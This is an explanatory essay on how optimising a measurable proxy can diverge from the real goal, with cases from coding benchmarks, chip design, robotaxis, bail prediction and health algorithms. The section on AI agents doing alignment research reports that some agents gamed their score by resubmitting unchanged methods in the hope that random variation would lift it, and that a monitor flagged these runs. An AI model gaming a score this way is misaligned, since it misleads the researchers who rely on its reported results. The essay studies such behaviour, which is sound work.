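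METR also converted the results into a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test scores and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' scores. The exact figures are unreliable because the benchmark's problems don't vary enough in length, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot. It is much less sure that the gap is widening over time. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by about 10 points a year, but that difference mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

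METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas the human changes in the control had gone through the usual process of comments and revision. Better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised changes that their projects had already adopted. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the 24 points apply to those models and that benchmark and should not be subtracted from today's scores.

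An earlier pilot, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's staff read 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and thought none of them were ready to use. The most common fault in those four was a lack of tests for the new code. The reviewers roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, while the tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. A change that passes the tests but isn't ready to use can therefore still save someone time, if checking it doesn't take too long.

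Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Some tests pass incomplete work, as METR found, but others reject correct work over details missing from the instructions. Where tests are too strict in this way, a model could score higher by learning to guess the missing details, but not by getting better at programming. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

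### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Engineers designing a computer chip have to decide where to put its large components, such as blocks of memory. A good arrangement keeps the chip fast and small and limits its power use, but finding out how good an arrangement is can take hours or days of further design work. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that learned to place the components by trial and error. As a proxy for quality, the system used a weighted sum of estimated wire length, how crowded the wiring is, and how densely the parts are packed, which a computer can calculate quickly.

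As well as scoring its layouts on the proxy, the Google team took them through the later stages of design with commercial software and compared the results with those of human engineers on blocks of the company's own AI chips. The team reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than the engineers' on all the main measures, including speed, power and area. It also reported that Google had used the method in a forthcoming chip.

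In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the method on publicly available designs. Google had published only part of its code, so they rebuilt the rest. Simulated annealing, the decades-old method that Petersen used to plan a route round the supermarket, generally did better than Google's method, and so did a commercial tool. They also found that the proxy score correlated poorly with the final measures of quality. If that is right, a layout can score better on the proxy without making a better chip. Kahng later retracted the favourable commentary he had written when *Nature* published the original paper.

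Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the same method. The critics had left out the stage in which the original system practised on other chip designs before it saw a new one. They had also used far less computing power, stopped the training too soon, and chosen designs for older manufacturing processes. On the practice stage, the critics answered that Google had not released a trained system for them to use, and that the notes published with its code described results with and without practice as comparable on one test design.

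*Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, with an addendum by its authors in September 2024. Google now calls the system AlphaChip and reports using it for several later generations of its chips. That is some evidence that the layouts are good enough for real products, but it doesn't establish that they are better than what engineers with the best other tools would have produced. Outsiders cannot repeat the original comparison because the chip designs are secret. Even if Google is right that the system beat its engineers, a simpler program might have beaten them too, and a comparison with people alone cannot test that.

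### AI agents as alignment researchers

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows how a research team can guard against being misled by its own score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct bad behaviour in small language models. The researchers chose ten kinds of behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

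The researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. This makes it hard to win by exploiting a weakness in one benchmark. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

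As the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each proposal. On all seven behaviours, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human proposal, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human proposal did not improve their results.

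Chen and colleagues stress that the people and the agents did not compete on equal terms. The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour. The comparison used the agents' best method, and the optimiser's curse biases its score upwards. For three of the seven behaviours, no human proposal that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero, which may reflect the difficulty of getting a method right first time as much as the quality of the ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

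Some agents sought higher scores without improving their methods. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three for its behaviour, but none became the method that the researchers reported.

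The best evidence that the methods work comes from measures the agents could not optimise. For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an unbiased test of the one they chose. They therefore tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and the methods improved on the untrained model in almost every case. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks compare trained models with untrained ones, so they support the claim that the agents found useful methods more strongly than the claim that the agents are better researchers than people.

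### Work that is hard to score

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that someone already knows how to measure. Much research has no such measure, and a researcher first has to judge which projects are worth doing.

Some of METR's latest tests call for this kind of judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* how well public models do tasks that bear on speeding up AI research. METR's original figures showed time horizons doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also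 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check. This works for much of mathematics and programming, but there is no quick way to tell whether a research direction was good. A model may therefore improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark, and its average score will then overstate its progress on other tasks, though it may still be improving at those too. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

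### When the score is the task

For a few tasks, the score measures almost everything people care about. The rules of chess define winning, so a program that reliably beats the world champion is better at winning chess games. The program chooses moves using a rough numerical estimate of how good each position is. That estimate may be wrong, but the rules still determine who wins. Luck can make one side look better than it is in a short match, but playing more games corrects for this. The score is inadequate only if people want something other than wins. For instance, a teacher may prefer an opponent whose mistakes a pupil can learn to exploit.

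Mathematical proof is the other standard example. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, observe that if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof, the score and the goal are the same. They contrast this with a model that speeds up software. Its code might pass every test the programmers supplied and still fail on an input they didn't test. A proof about the software can cover every possible input, which no finite list of tests can do when the inputs are unlimited.

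Searching harder does not make the answer worse when the checker is sound. If a program tries a million proofs and the checker accepts one, the theorem is as well established as if the first attempt had succeeded, because the checker makes no errors for the search to exploit. In the bound from the delivery example, this means the objective error ε is zero.

The remaining risk is in the statement of the theorem. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Someone might state that subtracting 1 from a natural number and then adding 1 always gives back the original number, and expect a proof. A program could correctly prove the opposite, because in Lean 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. The checker would be right to accept this proof, even though the person had ordinary subtraction in mind. A person therefore still has to read the statement and the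 definitions it relies on, though these are often far shorter than the proof.

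## Is beating people enough when the objective leaves out what they cared about?

Chess and formal proof are unusual in having a score that covers almost everything people want. Nobody has such a score for driving, running a court or caring for the sick. A driverless car may crash less often than people do, and a statistical model may be better than judges at forecasting who will miss a court date. Neither advantage settles whether people should hand over the job, because drivers and judges have duties that a crash count or a forecast leaves out.

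### The cost of waiting

The best argument for accepting an imperfect machine is that people are doing the job imperfectly in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American policy institute RAND compared a policy that allows driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one that keeps them off the market until they are 75% or 90% safer.

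RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios RAND examined. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they drive 80% of the miles in the United States. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070, the early launch has saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000. Launching early also saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, and waiting did not reduce long-run deaths in any of them.

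Very little of this difference comes from the first cars being 10% safer. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven a tenth of the miles that year, they would have prevented roughly 370 of those deaths. Most of the lives would be saved decades later, when much better cars have replaced most human driving, and an early launch makes that happen sooner. Kalra and Groves also assume that the software improves faster when more of these cars are on the road.

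The model calculates the deaths that would follow from its users' assumptions about the launch date, the speed of adoption and the rate of improvement. It does not forecast these inputs, and RAND presents it as a way to explore assumptions. Kalra warned that a public backlash after a single crash could stop the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the cars should be launched when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a robotics company that works on self-driving vehicles, and said this had no influence on the report.

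### What a crash rate leaves out

According to the robotaxi company Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Crash reports were not directly comparable, because until 2025 driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021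 and 2024, where human drivers would have had about 200. Its rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, though on a small sample.

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but in November 2026 California barred them from driving themselves on freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would include none of these incidents.

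The cars had done the same in the spring. Waymo's filing with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six such events in Phoenix in April and seven cars that drove between the cones into a closed lane near San Francisco on one day in May. It gives two causes, which could occur together. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause is a fault in the weights given to different hazards. People want a car to avoid danger, but not by swerving into a road crew. Waymo had updated the software in all 3,871 affected cars by the end of June, but the incursions started again in the autumn.

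Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists other conduct that a crash rate doesn't measure, such as parking in bike lanes, passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles. It also cites an estimate that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber's and Lyft's do, which adds to traffic. Some of this conduct could cause crashes, which a long enough record would eventually include. But if a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient suffers, no crash record will include that harm, because the delay didn't involve a collision.

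The record also includes limited evidence about freeways. Waymo only began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that the company keeps changing its cars and software, so results from older miles may not reliably predict how the current version will perform.

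RAND's argument also applies to the ban. If Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways too, sending their passengers back to human drivers will cause some injuries. The ban limits this harm by covering only the roads where the problems arose. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and it can return to California's freeways once it shows that its cars can cope with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

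### Bail in New York

It is harder to tell what a judge is trying to achieve than whether a driver should stay out of a road closure. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, the judge is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether a computer could make these decisions better.

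They had records of 758,027 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on 443,751 of them and tested it on another 110,938. The model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of those before it. It uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, to estimate the chance of a missed court date.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. One way around it relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, and on some judges releasing more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and let the model pick some of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. Since all these defendants had actually been released,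 the records show what each of them did.

In a more ambitious simulation, the model decided every case. When it released someone whom a judge had jailed, the researchers assumed that person would behave like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264, and 113 of those they released missed court. If the model also jailed 264, about 85 would miss court, a fall of 24.7%. If the number missing court stayed at 113, the model would need to jail only 154. The published version, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), gives that reduction in jailing as up to 41.9%. Both versions call the outcome "crime", although in the main New York results it means failing to appear. In data on serious charges from 40 large American counties, where "crime" also includes re-arrest, the gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime with equal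 jailing or 24.5% fewer people in jail with equal crime.

Judges see things that the records leave out, and perhaps they had good reason to think the people they jailed were dangerous. The researchers tested the worst case, in which every defendant jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. Even then, the model could achieve about 14% fewer missed court dates or 19% fewer people in jail (58.3% and 44.2% of the original gains, respectively), so the judges' hidden knowledge about risk could not explain the whole result.

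### Omitted payoffs

A judge may also care about something other than risk. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term *omitted payoff bias* for the error of calling a decision-maker mistaken based on one outcome when the decision-maker was weighing several.

A small calculation shows how it arises. Let *b* be the good that releasing a defendant does, *r* the risk of a missed court date and *c* the cost of one. Release is then worth b − cr, and jail counts as zero. Suppose that a judge released defendant A and jailed defendant B, and that the model would do the opposite. The model's choice changes the total value by

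c(r_A − r_B) − (b_A − b_B)

The simulation counts only the left-hand term. If *c* is 100 points and the risks are 30% for A and 20% for B, the model appears to gain 10 points by releasing B instead of A. But A may have a job and two small children, and B neither, so that releasing A does 15 points more good than releasing B. The swap then loses 5 points, and the judge's choice to release A was better, even though the simulation counts it as a mistake.

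Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law makes *b* less of a worry there. They would not draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where a judge must also consider remorse, retribution and deterrence, which nobody records. Even so, they tested several considerations that New York's judges might have weighed.

The most obvious omission from the objective was new crime. With jailing held constant, a model that ranked defendants only by the risk of a missed court date would also have cut re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A version trained on those three crimes would have cut re-arrests for them by 57.3% and still beaten the judges on court appearances. The judges may also have cared about racial equity. Minorities made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model would have jailed. When the researchers barred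 the model from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it lost almost none of its advantage. The model also did about as well when it had to match the city's release rate in every three-month period, so little of its advantage came from judges releasing risky people because the jails were full.

The data contain nothing about defendants' jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to argue indirectly, from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers reason that judges who were already making the best decisions by their own standards would have ignored the guidelines. This is the weakest of their tests, because a judge who weighs risk against family hardship will also change some decisions when given a better estimate of the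 risk, while caring just as much about the family. Some judges may defer to an official recommendation, which protects them from blame if a release goes wrong.

Another of their results has the same ambiguity. They trained a second model to imitate the judges, using only the recorded facts. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and missed court dates fell by 9.9%. When the model jailed the same number of defendants, missed court dates fell by 13.4%. The researchers conclude that anything else the judges reacted to in the courtroom was mostly noise. That is right if the judges were using this other information to estimate risk. But the data would show the same pattern if a judge had taken pity on a defendant after seeing their children in the courtroom.

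The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Both studies support the view that judges misjudge risk. Whether the model's decisions would be better overall depends on how much the unrecorded facts matter, and reanalyzing the same records can't settle that.

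### A risk score in front of a judge

The New York simulation also assumed that judges would follow the model. In practice, a judge receives a score and decides what to do with it, and Kleinberg and colleagues said that only a trial could show the result. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use. The score is based on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, and a separate set of rules turns it into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the assessment only if the case number was even.

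The first year brought 1,891 cases, and the two groups came out almost the same.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released without a cash payment | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Failed to appear | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance alone would often produce a difference in violent crime about this large. Imai and colleagues did find hints that seeing the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter with men whom the score rated as risky. They also concluded that the recommendations were probably too severe, unless one gives very great weight to preventing new crimes.

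*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), a follow-up by the same team (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues), compared the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. A decision counted as correct if it imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have misbehaved, or didn't impose it on someone who would have behaved without it. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following its recommendations automatically would have made them worse.

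This does not necessarily contradict the New York result, because the two algorithms had different tasks. Kleinberg and colleagues made their model jail exactly as many people as the judges did, so it could do better only by choosing better whom to jail. The Wisconsin recommendations came with their own cut-off between cash bail and release. If that cut-off is too strict, decisions can be poor even when the score ranks defendants quite well. The Wisconsin score is also much cruder, and the trial covered a single county.

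Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider evidence and found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial decisions and sentences. They point out that a tool can outperform judges on its own and still not improve their decisions when it only advises them, because judges often overrule it. Whether that is a waste depends on why judges overrule it, and so on what they care about.

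### When the target is wrong

In the courts, the dispute is over what the objective omits. In an American health programme, the objective obviously differed from the real aim. Hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated needs. To find these patients, many used a commercial algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Sick people do usually cost more, and insurers already record the cost.

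In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a health-care algorithm's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically enrolled patients in its care-management program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on each Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, partly because many Black patients had poorer access to care. A more accurate cost forecast would have reproduced this spending difference more closely.

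The researchers simulated removing the disparity by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Black patients' share of those picked for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures measure the size of the problem, though people often quote them as the effect of changing the target. The researchers also trained models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which removed 84% of the bias by their main measure.

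Doctors made the final decision on enrolment and could see when a patient was sicker than the score suggested. They corrected only a small part of the bias, much less than a better target would have. The study included no doctors who chose patients without the score, so it cannot show whether the hospital chose more fairly before using it. But the hospital did not need to go back to choosing patients without a score, because a better algorithm could be built from the same data.

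### The case against predicting people

Some critics think changes of this sort don't address the main problem. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) consider systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about them on the prediction. They examine eight consequential examples, including risk scores for courts, and argue that all eight share the same faults, which are hard to design away. They think the burden of proof should lie with the developers.

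Poor proxies are one of these faults. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Kleinberg and colleagues considered bail a suitable case for prediction because jail is known to remove the risk of a missed court date. But jail and release are not the only options. A defendant who is likely to miss court may need only a reminder or a lift, and a model that only ranks people by risk cannot identify who would benefit from that help.

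The critics also think that people's futures are hard to predict. The usual measure of a risk score is the probability that it ranks a random person who goes on to offend or miss court above a random person who does not. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the figures ran from 0.64 to 0.73. The remaining objections are that defendants need a way to contest a score, which uses up some of the time the system was meant to save, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the score.

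Defenders answer that human judges have most of the same faults. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on both the bail study and the health study, says that different judges treat the same kind of defendant very differently, and that the same judge decides differently from one day to the next. Judges also make predictions from the same criminal records, and may do it less accurately. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated a well-known experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. The result held under the original conditions, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. People did especially badly when they weren't told after each case whether they had been right.

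This reply is strongest against the objections about accuracy and consistency. It is weaker on the choice of remedy, since a judge can ask why a defendant missed the last hearing and arrange a reminder. A mistaken target in a widely used algorithm also affects every patient or defendant in the same direction, while one judge's odd opinions affect only that judge's cases and are partly offset by those of other judges. But Obermeyer and colleagues could find and measure the fault in the health algorithm, and the manufacturer could try a new target within months, whereas nobody can retrain a few hundred judges that way.

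### Better than whom?

Part of this disagreement is about what to compare the machine with. It makes sense to compare it with the best alternative the decision-maker could actually choose, which varies from one decision to another.

A regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis has to compare them with everyone who would otherwise drive, including the drunk and the tired, so the average driver is the right baseline. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a stricter one. Suppose that a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other nine-tenths then crash at about 56% of the average rate, so a car that is only 10% safer than average, RAND's threshold for an early launch, would be more dangerous than most of the people it replaced. A car with 82% fewer crashes than average would still be about three times as safe as those drivers. Reimer accepts human drivers as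 a starting point but thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they spread.

When a city decides what to pay for, the alternative to self-driving cars may be public transport rather than human drivers. Streetsblog cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of people on public transport, and argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard.

A model that beats judges on average may still do worse than the best of them. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this for the 25 New York judges with the most cases, and their model did better than each of them on missed court dates. But since judges normally keep the last word, a court deciding whether to buy a risk score should care most about whether judges do better with it than they do now. There was hardly any difference in the Wisconsin trial, which compared the two. The New York simulation compared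 the new model with judges who already had an older tool, a simple checklist, to guide them.

Developers are most likely to forget to compare their algorithm with another algorithm. Logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, also beat the New York judges. The more elaborate model gained 25% more, so logistic regression achieved four-fifths of that model's gain and is far easier to inspect. The hospital's algorithm may well have been better than nothing, but if a model with a better target would cost hardly any more to run, there is little reason to keep the old one, however it compares with doctors.

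### Who bears the losses

Even against the right alternative, a better average can leave some people worse off. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 100 people in other vehicles and 2 road workers in a year. Robotaxis replace them and injure 10 people in other vehicles and 8 road workers. Total injuries have fallen by 82%, from 102 to 18, but the road workers' risk has quadrupled. Nobody could rule out such a shift from the overall figure alone, so a road worker would have good reason to ask for a separate one. These numbers are invented. Waymo's construction incidents hurt nobody, and by the company's count, its cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

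Similar shifts occur when people use risk scores. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about defendants and some judges also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. For affluent defendants, the estimate lowered the probability of a jail sentence from 59.5% to 44.4%. For relatively poor ones, it raised the probability from 45.8% to 61.2%. The two changes nearly cancel out, so an average over equal numbers of affluent and poor defendants would have shown almost no effect.

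Following the New York model, too, would mean jailing some people whom the judges had released. If the aim is to jail the same number of people, each defendant freed is matched by another who is jailed and who gains nothing from the better average. Some would say this is fair if the newly jailed really are riskier. Others would object that most people jailed on a forecast would have appeared in court. Even among the 1% of released defendants whom the model rated most likely to miss court, 56.4% did so and the rest appeared.

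A designer can protect a group by adding a limit to the objective, as Kleinberg and colleagues did when they stopped their model from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had. The limit led to almost no additional missed court dates. They could set it because the data recorded race, but they could not have protected parents of small children the same way, because nobody had recorded which defendants had small children.

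## When does pursuing a simplified objective leave things worse than before?

The New York bail model could do only limited harm to defendants' families because Kleinberg and colleagues fixed the number of people it could jail. Without that limit, a program whose only objective was to minimise missed court dates would have jailed every defendant. Nobody would have missed court, but most people would think the result far worse than the judges' decisions.

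*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model of when optimising an incomplete objective leaves things worse than before.

### Competing for the same resources

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, other things being equal. Each feature has a *lower bound*, the smallest value it can take. All the features draw on a limited resource, such as money or time, so beyond some point people can have more of one only by accepting less of another. The proxy includes only some of the features and rises with each of those. An algorithm changes the state until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows.

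Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality.

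Suppose none of the four features can fall below zero. The best possible state has 5 of each, a total of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero, a total of about 14.1. A site that started with 1, 3, 6 and 6 had a total of 16, so optimising the proxy would leave it almost 2 points worse off. Adding diversity to the proxy would raise the final total to 17.3, above the starting total, while a proxy of revenue alone would lower it to 10. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated their example, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy.

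Their first theorem is that if the process settles at a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the website had reached its highest possible proxy score with diversity still above its lower bound. Its designers could cut diversity a little without lowering the score, and use the freed space to raise revenue. That would raise the proxy score, so the original score was not the highest possible.

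The proof works only if the omitted feature uses up something that the proxy needs. Petersen's program for sweeping a supermarket floor ignored sharp turns but gained nothing from them, since a smooth route can be as short as a jagged one. The number of turns was therefore left to chance, not pushed to its worst possible value. Some omitted features even improve along with the proxy. For example, a delivery company that cuts its mileage also cuts exhaust fumes, whether or not its objective includes them.

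It is also not always bad for an omitted feature to reach its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, where the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is *y* alone. A unit of *y* uses as much of the resource as a unit of *x* but is worth twice as much, so the best choice is to put everything into *y* and leave *x* at its minimum, which is also what maximizing the proxy does.

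### Two features and two starting points

In Neth's main example, true value is x + y, where *x* might be happiness and *y* beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each additional unit of happiness uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. Going from 2 to 3 takes 4 units of the resource, and going from 3 to 4 takes 8. The best state therefore has equal amounts of both, with 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. That makes *x* and *y* about 3.32 each and the true value about 6.64.

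Beauty is hard to measure, so suppose the proxy is happiness alone. Happiness is highest when beauty is zero, which uses 2⁰ = 1 unit of the resource and leaves 19 for happiness. Happiness then reaches log₂ 19, or about 4.25, and with no beauty, the true value is the same.

Someone who starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, ends up slightly better off, but someone who starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, ends up much worse off.

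| Start | True value at start | Highest value on the way | True value at end | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |

Both rows have the same best state and the same final state, so the ideal loss is the same. Only the actual loss depends on the starting state.

The decline in true value would be easy to miss in practice, because true value rises first. When happiness and beauty are both 3, they use 8 + 8 = 16 of the 20 units. An algorithm that uses the four spare units first can raise happiness to log₂ 12, about 3.58, without reducing beauty, and true value rises from 6 to 6.58. After that, happiness can rise only if beauty falls. At first, a small gain in happiness reduces beauty by one and a half times as much. When happiness reaches 4 and beauty has fallen to 2, true value is back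 to 6 and the reduction is four times the gain. It reaches 19 times the gain at the very end, and beauty falls by two units over the last quarter of a unit of happiness.

There is more room to improve from (2, 2). Happiness can double to 4 before beauty has to fall, which raises true value from 4 to 6. After that, the path is the same as from (3, 3), and most of the gain disappears.

True value rises initially only if the algorithm uses spare resources first, which the model doesn't require. The algorithm could instead go straight from (3, 3) to (3.1, 0), since that state has more happiness, and true value would fall at once from 6 to 3.1. Both routes lead to the same final state.

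The first theorem also applies to a proxy that nobody values for itself. Suppose a school cares only about how much its pupils understand but measures their test scores. Scores and understanding may rise and fall together as long as teachers teach normally. But if practising for tests takes time away from teaching the subject, the highest scores come from spending every lesson on practice. Neth suggests that this kind of competition helps explain why two correlated quantities often stop being correlated once people start to optimise one of them.

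### How far true value can fall

In Neth's example, true value stops falling at 4.25 only because beauty cannot go below zero. Suppose beauty could fall to −10, with negative numbers standing for ugliness. An algorithm that maximised happiness would reduce beauty to −10, because doing so would free almost one more unit of the resource. Happiness would rise from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would fall to about −5.7. Since happiness can never exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, lowering beauty's bound further would reduce true value without limit.

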